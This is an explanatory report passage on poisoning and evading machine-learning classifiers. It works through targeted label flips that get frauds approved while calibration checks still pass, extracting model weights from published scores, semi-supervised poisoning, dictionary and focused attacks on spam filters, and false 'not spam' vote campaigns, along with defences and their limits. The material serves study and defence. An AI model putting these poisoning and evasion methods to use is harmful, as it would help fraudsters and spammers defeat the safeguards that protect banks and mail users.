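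Something similar has allegedly happened outside machine learning. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), together with Florida's attorney general, accused Chargebacks911, a firm that helps merchants contest disputed card payments, of letting clients run "microtransactions" from 2013 to 2019. These allegedly inflated the clients' total number of payments and so lowered the share that customers disputed, which card networks monitor. One example of a limit in the complaint is 100 or more disputes in a month and a dispute rate of at least 0.9%. A merchant with 150 disputes in 10,000 payments could get below that rate by adding 6,700 small, undisputed payments.

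The firm settled in November 2023 and said that the settlement was "not an admission of wrongdoing", according to PYMNTS's *FTC Bars Chargebacks911 From Using Deceptive Practices*. The case suggests that some merchants would pay for the trick, but it isn't evidence that the trick works on a trained classifier, because the rate in question is a fixed ratio.

### Little experimental evidence

Researchers have considered attacks on the mix of data since at least 2014. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) recommends that evaluators specify whether an attack changes the class priors, and by how much. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes attackers who bias the sampling from attackers who bias the labels. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes attacks that change only the order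 of the training examples.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to deliberately skew a classifier's class mix while keeping every label true, and the nearest studies differ in important ways. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attacker who withholds data, such as a participant in a legal project who holds back every document about one statute, but it presents this only as a concept and calls it less frequent than other attacks. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) proves that an attacker who can add unlimited examples can make a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each feature separately, as unfair as possible between groups. But the added examples have randomly drawn features, so they don't describe real people, and it makes little sense to ask whether their labels are true.

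There is more direct evidence that skew helps an attacker who does falsify labels. *RPP* (2026) reports backdoor experiments that kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while making the class sizes more unequal. As the imbalance grew, the attack succeeded more often and existing defences became less reliable. Many of these defences rely on whole-dataset statistics, which the large classes dominate, so they can miss a trigger among the few examples of a rare class.

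## When does a confident score become a weakness?

Suppose a bank approves every payment with a fraud score below 0.2, blocks every payment that scores above 0.9 and sends the rest to an analyst. Some spam filters work similarly, with an "unsure" band between spam and legitimate mail. A wrong score in the middle band does limited harm because an analyst reviews the payment and may still decide correctly. Nobody reviews payments in the other two bands, so an attacker who wants a fraud to go through without review has to get its score below 0.2.

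Thresholds like these make sense only if the scores match real frequencies. If they do, at most about one in ten payments the bank blocks is genuine.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To measure how far a classifier falls short of this, a tester sorts its predictions into bins by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

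ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average score in bin − observed frequency in bin|

Guo and colleagues compare the confidence in the predicted class with accuracy. For a fraud detector, it is more useful to compare the fraud score with the share of payments that are fraudulent, as in this invented test on 1,000 payments:

| Average score | Payments | Frauds | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
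| 0.02 | 900 | 27 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 32 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The ECE is only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.021, or 2.1%, even though a quarter of the payments in the top bin are genuine and their scores imply one in twenty. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here.

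A low ECE doesn't show that a classifier is useful. A detector that gave all 1,000 payments a score of 0.074, the overall share of fraud, would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't distinguish fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) reports a training run that collapsed, leaving a model that gave nearly the same score to every class and had an ECE of 0.0001.

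Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks of the time were overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. During one stretch of training, the test error of a 110-layer network fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated.

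To correct a network's confidence scores, Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number chosen to fit some held-out labels. They assume that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the cases the classifier will be used on, but poisoned labels break that assumption.

### Two kinds of flip, two kinds of failure

Suppose somebody randomly relabels 40% of the 10,000 frauds in the bank's training data as legitimate. By the noisy-score formula, a payment with true fraud probability p now gets a score of 0.6p. Even a payment that is certain to be fraudulent scores only 0.6, so the automatic block never fires. Flipping just 10% of the fraud labels would also stop it, because the highest possible score would then be 0.9.

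The payments that the bank used to block now go to the analysts. The extra reviews cost money, and an attacker might want to overwhelm the analysts, but a person still sees the most obvious frauds. A payment also now scores below 0.2 whenever its true probability of fraud is below one third, so the bank approves some payments that an analyst would previously have checked.

Suppose the attacker picks one region of the input space, such as large gift-card purchases from week-old accounts. The training data contain 200 such payments, all fraudulent, and the attacker relabels 180 of them as legitimate. The classifier then gives a new payment of this kind a fraud score of 0.1, and the bank approves it without review.

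| | Random flips | Flips in one region |
|---|---|---|
| False labels | 4,000 | 180 |
| Share of all fraud labels | 40% | 1.8% |
| Score of a certain fraud in the region | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| What the bank does with it | Sends it to an analyst | Approves it |

If every payment in the region is fraudulent, the attacker has to flip more than 80% of the fraud labels there to get such payments approved. If half the payments were genuine, the score would start at 0.5, and flipping just over 60% of the fraud labels would be enough.

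All these scores are based on a classifier that averages over similar payments and can tell the region apart from the rest. A simpler model might spread the effect of the 180 labels over many other payments, which would weaken the attack. A network that memorised individual labels would be harder to predict, and might give a score near zero to some payments that are certainly fraudulent, even when the flips were random.

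### Why the calibration check passes

Before using the detector, the bank tests it on a random fifth of its labelled data, held back from training. If the attacker corrupted the labels before the split, the held-back data should contain about 40 frauds from the region, 36 of them labelled legitimate. The detector scores payments in that region 0.1, and 10% of them are labelled as fraud, so the test shows no gap. After random flips, payments that are certain to be fraud score 0.6, and 60% of them are labelled as fraud. Both detectors look perfectly calibrated because the test compares their scores with labels that are wrong in the same proportions as the training labels.

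Correct test labels would expose the random flips at once, since every payment in the 0.6 bin would turn out to be fraud. The bank might not need those labels, because it would notice that it was no longer blocking any payments.

The attack on one region could go undetected even in a test with correct labels. Suppose the bank checks a million payments, including 200 frauds from the region that each score 0.1. Another 4,800 payments have the same score, and 480 of them are fraudulent, which matches the score. The bin then holds 680 frauds among 5,000 payments, or 13.6%. The gap of 3.6 points adds less than 0.0002 to the ECE. Calibration describes the average of all the payments with the same score, so a group made up entirely of frauds can go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary payments.

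Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, worked out how wrong labels bias the ECE and tested the consequences. They show that a larger test set generally doesn't remove the bias, and that taking the majority label from several annotators may not remove it either.

In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on the original labels of four public datasets, one of them about credit defaults. They then simulated two to four annotators who mislabelled held-out examples at random, with different error rates for each class, and recalibrated the classifiers' scores to fit these labels. On the credit data, this recalibration made the scores less trustworthy. Their expected calibration error (ECE), measured against the original labels, rose from 8.4% to between 9.1% and 12.5%, depending on the method.

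The same thing happened with photographs that people had actually mislabelled. Recalibrating to fit the annotators' answers lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.8% to 0.45% when measured against those same answers, but raised it when measured against the reference labels.

Hanada and Futami's remedy inverts the noisy-score formula. If annotators miss a share a of frauds and wrongly mark a share b of genuine payments, each label y (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate) becomes (y − b)/(1 − a − b). With a = 0.4 and b = 0, a fraud label becomes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and a legitimate label stays at 0. Among cases that are certain to be fraud, 60% have a fraud label, so the corrected labels average 1, as they should. Hanada and Futami estimated a and b from several annotators' answers and reduced the ECE on the credit data to between 1.5% and 5.5%. On a dataset of medical spending, however,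 one version of the correction made the scores worse.

The method requires the error rates to be the same for all frauds. An attacker who concentrates label flips in one region violates this condition. If the bank correctly estimated that 1.8% of its fraud labels were wrong, the correction would raise the region's fraud rate from 0.1 to only 0.102. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a correction that needs only the average noise rate in each bin, which is easier to estimate than whether each label is wrong. But it assumes uniform noise, and would probably also undercorrect a region that shares its bin with thousands of other payments.

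### What experiments have measured

The best direct measurements of calibration after label flips come from Khan and Misri, who tested their ticket-routing model on items with unaltered labels. Their figures, in per cent, allow the average confidence to be worked out as well:

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 93.5 | 7.0 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7 | 82.1 | 6.4 |
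| 20%, at random | 83.5 | 71.2 | 13.1 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1 | 53.8 | 24.4 |
| 20%, to a confusable option | 79.4 | 72.2 | 8.9 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, average confidence was below 60%, the maximum that this flip rate allows. A system that acted alone only when its confidence was above 0.9 would presumably have sent nearly every case to a person, although Khan and Misri didn't test one.

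The expected calibration error (ECE) was a poor guide to the damage. Flipping 10% of the labels turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one, but the ECE fell slightly because it measures only the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction. Flipping labels between easily confused classes did more damage than random flips at the same rate, yet left the model looking better calibrated.

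Part of the loss of confidence may come from the recalibration step, since the training program fitted its temperatures on some of the same corrupted data. No run separated the effect of corruption on recalibration from its effect on training.

The choice of loss function also affects calibration. In the sign-language experiments with 20% label noise, the most accurate of the three losses was designed to tolerate wrong labels, but it had the worst expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.37. The best-calibrated loss had an ECE of 0.24.

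No attacker chose the flips in these experiments. They therefore give some support to the claim that random flips make a classifier underconfident. The claim that 180 well-placed flips get frauds approved rests instead on the arithmetic and on targeted attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, who measured errors but not confidence.

The evidence that classifiers can be confidently wrong is stronger for attacks that change the inputs than for attacks on the training data. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) describes tests in which models chose actions after reading pages with planted material. With one kind of false evidence, they were right 36.6% of the time, but their average confidence was 76.0%. Raising the confidence threshold sometimes increased the error rate among the decisions that still met it. Although these attacks did not target the training data, the result suggests that a stricter threshold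 may not filter out an attacker's successes.

### When confident guesses become labels

In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions. The designer labels a few examples by hand, trains a model on them and lets it guess the labels of a much larger unlabelled set. The training program then treats the guesses as labels. One such method, UDA, accepts a guess when the model's confidence in it passes 0.95.

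*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) shows how an attacker can exploit this weakness without supplying any labels. To make the model classify a particular photograph of a truck as a bird, the attacker finds a correctly labelled image of a bird in the training data, makes a series of images that gradually blend the bird into the truck, and adds the series to the unlabelled data.

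The model soon recognises the bird. The next image is nearly identical, so the model classifies it as a bird too, with growing confidence, and begins to train on that prediction. The label spreads from image to image until it reaches the truck. In one training run that Carlini recorded, the model had learned the first image after about ten passes through the data, and the label reached the last one at around the eightieth.

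On CIFAR-10, with 40 labelled images, the attack worked in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch, a leading method at the time. It added about 50 images, or 0.1% of the unlabelled data. Across three methods and three datasets, it succeeded 67% of the time at that rate and 91% at 0.5%. Accuracy on ordinary test images didn't change. In 1,600 further runs with less training, the attack on FixMatch succeeded 51% of the time.

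Carlini found that the more accurate methods were easier to poison, probably because they extract more from unlabelled data. Increasing the number of hand-made labels from 40 to 4,000 reduced the attack's successes against UDA from five in eight attempts to two, but FixMatch remained as vulnerable as before. Having people check the unlabelled data would stop many attacks, but it would also remove the reason for using it.

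Carlini's attacks targeted image classifiers from 2021, and the attacker usually knew at least one labelled training example. Without that knowledge, about half the attacks succeeded at a poisoning rate of 1%. But the mechanism applies to any system that turns confident predictions into training labels, and a bank that labels approved, undisputed payments as legitimate does something similar.

Whether the bank's error reinforces itself depends on how many victims report the fraud. The training data contain 200 gift-card frauds, 20 of which still have a fraud label. Suppose 200 more occur, and the bank approves them all. If no victims report them, the region has 20 fraud labels among 400 payments, and its score falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If half the victims report them, the region has 120 fraud labels, its score rises to 0.30, and new payments of this kind go to an analyst. With repeated retraining,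 the score moves towards the share of frauds that victims report. The error lasts only if that share stays below the 0.2 threshold, so the attacker's best targets are frauds that victims overlook.

### What a published score gives away

A service that returns its scores makes attacks easier. A fraudster who only learns that the bank blocked his payment has to guess what to change. If he also sees that the fraud score was 0.94, and that halving the amount lowers it to 0.91 while using an older account lowers it to 0.40, he can tell that changing the account helps him more.

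Exact scores can reveal all the parameters of a simple model. In logistic regression, log(s/(1 − s)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + c, where s is the score, the x's are the features, the w's are the weights and c is a constant. Each query with known features therefore gives one linear equation in the weights and c. If the model has 30 features and a fraudster can set them all freely, he needs only 31 suitable queries to solve for the weights and c. He can then calculate the score of any payment.

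Scores would especially help a poisoner, because he could watch his false labels take effect. If the score for his chosen kind of payment fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and then 0.3 over successive updates while the bank's decision stayed the same, he would know from the scores that the attack was working.

Bursztein advises designers to give as little feedback as possible, to delay it, and to withhold confidence scores. He also recommends limiting how often anyone can test the system, for example per account or internet address, though he concedes that such limits have encouraged a black market in accounts and addresses. His advice comes from experience with Google's defences, and he doesn't measure how much hiding the scores slows an attacker. Hiding them can't stop an attacker altogether, because the attacker can still learn from the system's decisions.

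### Cleaning the data with a poisoned model

Many methods for finding wrong labels rely on a classifier's confidence. They remove or correct examples whose recorded label gets a low score. This works after the random flips. A transaction that is certainly fraudulent gets a fraud score of 0.6, so a correct "fraud" label on it scores 0.6 and a false "legitimate" label scores 0.4, which makes the false label look more suspicious.

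In the gift-card region, the same method makes the classifier worse. The poisoned classifier gives each of the 180 false labels a score of 0.9, because its predictions match them, and gives each of the 20 correct fraud labels 0.1. A program that removes low-scoring labels will delete those 20, leaving 180 payments all labelled legitimate, and the retrained classifier will give such frauds a fraud score of zero.

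The method fails here because most of the region's labels are false, even though false labels are rare overall. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that predict a number instead of a class. With enough poison, the clean examples can have larger errors than the poisoned ones, so a defence that rejects examples with large errors removes the clean ones.

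### Prediction sets under poisoning

Conformal prediction replaces a single score with a set of labels. The bank first takes, say, 1,000 labelled payments that it didn't use for training, and notes the score the classifier gives to each payment's recorded label. It then chooses a cut-off that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new payment, the prediction set contains every label whose score reaches the cut-off. If new payments come from the same distribution as the 1,000, the set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time. The bank could act automatically when the set contains one label, and call an analyst when it contains both or neither.

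This guarantee, called coverage, is an average over all payments. When fraud is rare, a system can meet it and still miss every fraud, just as a useless detector can have high accuracy. A stricter version requires coverage for each class separately, but it still allows the system to miss a share of frauds, and the 200 gift-card frauds could fall within that share.

An attacker who can alter the 1,000 calibration payments can move the cut-off in either direction. If he flips the labels of 100 payments that the classifier is very confident about, the false labels get scores near zero and fill the lowest tenth. The cut-off drops to almost zero, nearly every set contains both labels, and the analysts have to review nearly every payment. If he instead adds 1,000 easy, correctly labelled payments, the lowest tenth of the 2,000 scores is the 200 lowest honest ones. The cut-off rises, and coverage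 of honest payments falls to about 80%. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes both attacks for systems in which several participants pool their calibration scores and some of them lie.

Accidental noise in the calibration labels is often less harmful. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that, under some simplified conditions, the prediction sets still cover the true label as often as they should. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) reports that coverage can be too high or too low under more general noise.

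*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) also covers poisoned training data. Poisoning the training data alone can't normally break the average guarantee, because it holds for any fixed classifier, however bad. But poisoning can still change the prediction sets for particular inputs. An attacker who knows the calibration examples might also make the classifier behave differently on them than on new cases.

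One defence splits the training data into 100 parts and trains a separate classifier on each. One poisoned example can affect only one classifier, and the score for a class is based on the share of classifiers that vote for it. The defence splits the calibration data in a similar way, builds a prediction set from each part, and keeps the classes that appear in enough of the sets. It can then calculate, for each test image, whether a given number of poisoned examples could remove a class from that image's prediction set.

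They tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with 1,000 calibration images and a target coverage of 90%:

| Poisoned examples | Sets certain not to lose a class | Average classes per set |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for calibration | over 93% | 0.94 |
| 4 for training | over 34% | 3.18 |
| 3 for calibration and 3 for training | over 31% | 3.41 |

The percentages are guarantees against the worst possible attack, so a real attack would probably change fewer sets. But four poisoned images among the 50,000 used for training voided the guarantee for most sets. The defence against training poison also produced sets with more than three classes on average, so a person would have to review most images. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) instead uses prediction sets to detect poisoning. It proves that an effective attack leaves certain sets with no label in common,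 which rarely happens without an attack.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) measures the effect of restoring a broken coverage guarantee in a system that either acts on a model's answer or passes the question to a person. The attacker put pressure on the model during use and did not alter its training data. Recalibrating on examples collected under the same pressure brought coverage back to 90%, but the system then handled 3.6% of questions alone, compared with 44.6% without an attack. The repair also requires the defender to know which cases the attacker has touched, and a defender who knew that could discard them instead.

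## How have spam filters been poisoned?

Spammers have long added random words to their messages to confuse filters, but this mostly fails. In 2004, Graham-Cumming tested it on POPFile, a filter that learns from its user's mail, and only 0.04% of the messages with added words got through (*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, 2006).

A second method worked better. He put a web bug in each message, a remote image whose loading shows that the message arrived. He then trained a filter of his own to find out which random words the delivered messages had contained. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a short list of words that could get spam through. This method fails if the user's email program doesn't load remote images.

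Both methods were evasion, because neither changed what POPFile had learned. People at the time still called such tricks "Bayesian poisoning", after Bayes' theorem, which filters like POPFile use to combine the evidence from each word. Graham-Cumming noticed that companies' opinions on whether the tricks worked matched the products they sold. Two that sold other kinds of filter warned of the danger, and one that sold a Bayesian filter played it down.

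In 2006 he tried an attack that did corrupt the training data. Some filters estimate how typical a word is of spam by dividing the number of spam messages that contain it by the total number of spam messages. A spam consisting of one made-up word raises that total without adding to the count for any real spam word, so enough of these messages should make every real spam word look less typical. He sent 341,700 of them to a filter that retrained itself on its own classifications. The share of real spam it caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, or one extra spam delivered for about every 3,400 junk messages. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

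Five months later, Guillion and Graham-Cumming needed only three messages to attack the spam filter POPFile, as they describe in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006). POPFile counted every repetition of a word. In one user's mail, the word "one" was 1.153 times as common in legitimate messages as in spam, so a single occurrence was very weak evidence that a message was legitimate. But 1,000 repetitions multiplied the odds that it was legitimate by 1.153¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶², and a drug advertisement padded in this way reached the inbox.

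The filter is poisoned when a user corrects it for letting through a padded spam. If the spam repeats a word 1,000 times, marking it as spam adds 1,000 to that word's spam count. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent POPFile three spams, each containing "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times, and correctly marked them as spam. POPFile then rejected a friendly note that thanked its recipient and promised a reply next week. They had picked the three words to match that note, though a spammer who sent hundreds of messages might hit on them by chance. The probabilities they print for the rejected note are identical to those for an unrelated spam earlier in the article, so those figures are probably a copying error. Capping how often the filter counts a word in one message would stop the attack.

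### How SpamBayes scores a message

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the SpamBayes filter with messages containing many different words. Repeating a word would not have helped, because SpamBayes counts each word once per message. The researchers assumed an organisation that uses one filter for everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, for example every week. The attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers, and the organisation always correctly labels his messages as spam. The researchers add that an attacker who could get his messages labelled as legitimate might do more harm.

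SpamBayes first gives each word w a raw score:

P(w) = share of spam containing w ÷ (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

Suppose the organisation has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a client's name occurs in five of the legitimate messages and in no spam. The attacker then sends 101 messages that contain the name:

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
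|---|---|---|
| Spam containing the name | 0 of 5,000 | 101 of 5,101 (1.98%) |
| Legitimate mail containing the name | 5 of 5,000 (0.1%) | 5 of 5,000 (0.1%) |
| Raw score | 0 | 0.95 |

SpamBayes then pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) ÷ (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the strength of the pull. With s = 1 and x = 0.5, the name's final score rises from 0.08 to 0.95, so smoothing hardly helps.

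The same attack barely affects common words. The raw score of a word found in 40% of legitimate mail and 20% of spam rises from 0.33 to 0.35. But any word that occurred in no spam and in fewer than 99 of the 5,000 legitimate messages now scores above 0.5 and counts as evidence of spam. Names, project titles and jargon often fit this description, and they are some of the best evidence that a message is legitimate.

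To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

I = (1 + H − S) ÷ 2, where H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ log f(w))

Here n is the number of words, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S has the same formula as H, with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). H is close to 1 when most words have high scores, and S is close to 1 when most have low scores. If the evidence is balanced, H equals S and the message scores 0.5.

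By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate if its score is at most 0.15 and as spam if it is above 0.9. Anything in between is "unsure". For a legitimate message with ten telling words, each scoring 0.05, the formula shows how many of them an attacker has to raise to 0.95:

| Words raised | Message score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | Legitimate |
| 2 | 0.06 | Legitimate |
| 3 | 0.23 | Unsure |
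| 5 | 0.50 | Unsure |
| 8 | 0.94 | Spam |

Three words out of ten are enough to stop the filter from classifying a message as "legitimate". Nelson and colleagues consider "unsure" nearly as bad as "spam" for legitimate mail. The user still has to pick it out from the spam, either in a separate folder or in the inbox, depending on where the email program puts unsure messages.

### Sending the filter a dictionary

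If an attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail, the best attack message would contain every word the victim might receive. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the scores of other words, and a message's score never falls when one of its words becomes more suspicious, so extra words never weaken the attack.

Nelson and colleagues approximated an unlimited vocabulary with two word lists, a spelling dictionary of 98,568 English words and the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages from a public collection, half of them spam, and added the attack messages. With 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list, or 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and common misspellings found in real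 mail. A simulated attack with an unlimited vocabulary soon made the filter classify all legitimate mail as spam.

The figure of 1% is a little misleading, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, those in the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so an attack message was on average about 300 times as long as an ordinary one. At 1%, the attacker would have written about three-quarters of the text in the training set.

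An administrator could refuse to train on such large messages. The attacker could respond by splitting the dictionary into 20 parts, but each word would then occur in only about five of his 101 messages, and the raw score of the client's name would rise to just under 0.5 instead of 0.95. To restore the full effect, he would have to send roughly 2,000 messages, about 20 times as many. Nelson and colleagues say that attackers could adapt to checks on message size or word frequencies, but they don't estimate the cost.

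### Blocking one message

A focused attack trains the filter to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the message's words, like the competitor's name and products, and sends spam containing them. Nelson and colleagues tested this on an inbox of 5,000 messages, sending 300 attack messages against each of 20 legitimate targets. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target, the filter stopped classifying 60% of the targets as legitimate.

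The ten-word example shows why so few guesses can be enough. The words he fails to guess become slightly less suspicious, because the 300 new spam messages don't contain them and so lower the share of spam containing those words. But the words he guesses become more suspicious by a much larger amount.

The 60% figure has a standard error of about 11 percentage points because there were only 20 targets. The attack also needed a fair amount of mail: Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 messages as 16% of the original inbox, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

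The focused attack is probably more worrying for a working filter because it is harder to notice. Its messages can be ordinary in length, and a user who loses one bid may never know it was sent, whereas people soon notice a filter that rejects a third of legitimate mail.

### Two defences for SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues also tested two defences. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, measures how much harm each new message does before the filter trains on it:

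1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, and discard the new message if the average harm is too great.

RONI rejected every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary spams that Nelson and colleagues tested. Training on a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for an ordinary spam. The two groups were clearly separated, but the test was small, and its design magnified the harm because a single message made up almost 5% of the 21-message training set, far more than it would in a real inbox. An attack message containing only part of the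 dictionary might do less harm and fall below the cut-off for rejection.

RONI failed against the focused attack because the attack targets one future message and the validation set contains only past ones. The attack messages therefore looked no worse than ordinary spam. A larger validation set would help only if it happened to include mail similar to the target.

The other defence keeps the poisoned messages and moves the cut-offs. Nelson and colleagues reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so the two might still be separable at a different point on the scale. They trained the filter on half the data and scored the other half. For any possible cut-off t, they calculated:

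g(t) = spam scoring below t ÷ (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

For a score t, g(t) is the share of errors that would be missed spam if t were the only cut-off. The lower cut-off is the score where g(t) is 0.05, and the upper cut-off is the score where it is 0.95. A milder version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

With the new cut-offs, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also labelled almost all the spam "unsure", even when the attack messages were only 1% of the training set. This is probably because most spam already scored close to 1 and couldn't rise further, while the scores of legitimate mail rose towards it. Nelson and colleagues count both defences as successes in their conclusion, but a filter that is unsure about nearly all spam leaves most of the sorting to its users.

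Their results apply most directly to filters that rely only on word scores. They expect similar attacks to work on BogoFilter and SpamAssassin's learning component, which use much the same algorithm, but SpamAssassin also uses other checks.

### False "not spam" votes

Spammers usually want their mail delivered, and on large webmail services they could try to achieve this more directly by falsely voting "not spam" than by padding messages with words. *The War Against Spam* explains that in 2007 Google combined users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" with automatic verdicts to track how much spam each internet address and domain sent. Gmail immediately marked mail from senders with very poor records as spam. The clicks also supplied much of the training data for its learned rules. Because many users hardly ever opened their spam folders, honest "not spam" votes were scarce, and a spammer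 needed fewer false ones to outnumber them.

Microsoft accused a group of spammers of exploiting this weakness in Hotmail. Its lawsuit, *Microsoft Corporation v. Boris Mizhen, et al.*, alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). Scarrow was in charge of safety services at Microsoft, so this account gives only the company's side.

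Claburn (2010), in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, reports from the complaint that one defendant allegedly created verified accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, a million would cost $15,000. The defendants also allegedly joined Microsoft's own reporting programmes under false pretences to get detailed data about their mail. An attacker with such data doesn't have to infer the filter's behaviour from the few messages he sends to himself.

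Unusually, the complaint also describes an effect. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports the allegation that the group moved up to 200,000 of its own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes, and that an associate then showed Microsoft the statistics as proof that people wanted the mail and persuaded the company to unblock it. If this is right, the false votes misled Microsoft's staff, but it isn't clear how much they had also changed the filter. Automated defences against poisoned training data wouldn't have prevented the staff's decision unless they also cleaned the statistics the staff consulted.

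In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to vote "not spam" from accounts they had taken over. This practice, which the researchers call vote gaming, improves the reputation of the spammers' IP addresses and lets them send from those addresses for longer.

Ramachandran and colleagues grouped accounts by their voting behaviour and identified 1.1 million as potentially compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. At a provider with 100 million honest accounts, that rate would produce 170,000 false alarms. Even so, the 1.1 million flagged accounts suggest a very large attack. Limits on votes per account are less effective at that scale, because a spammer with a million accounts needs only one vote from each.

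The four Gmail campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 followed the same pattern. Bursztein attributes such attempts to some of the most advanced spammer groups, but he doesn't report whether any of them got more spam delivered. The repeated attempts suggest that spammers expected them to work, but that is weaker evidence of success than a measured change in the filter. Gmail combined a reputation system with a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and other methods. An attack that shifted one of these might have made little difference to the final classification, so the SpamBayes results can't be carried over to Gmail.

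### False reports against legitimate senders

People can use the "spam" button to harm someone else. Most providers look for multiple reports, according to Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?*, so one mistaken click should do little, but an organised group can supply many clicks.

Bursztein's examples of this abuse come from outside email. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its ranking. He also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" against a competitor. He advises designers never to let reports trigger a penalty before checking that the reports are genuine. He also warns that whoever benefits from fake votes may not have bought them, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to hide their own or to get those people punished. These cases show that people misuse feedback buttons, but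 they don't measure how false reports affect a trained mail filter.

### Kaspersky attacks its own filter

A rival could also get a company's mail blocked without reporting anything, by sending spam that resembles the company's messages. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security firm Kaspersky tried this on its own product. The target was DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious messages so the rest of the system can recheck them later.

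DeepQuarantine examines only a message's technical headers: their order, the message identifier and the name of the program that sent the message. Its training labels come from Kaspersky's main spam engine, which also reads the body. An attacker can exploit this difference by copying the header style of a company he wants to harm and filling the body with known phishing links. The engine correctly labels the message as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns to associate the company's headers with spam.

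Kaspersky's researchers added such headers to both the training and the test data, at several rates up to 10%. At about 5%, the network tended strongly to quarantine the company's real mail. Precision and recall hardly changed, presumably because the company's real messages were a tiny part of the test data and every planted header that the network classified as spam counted as correct.

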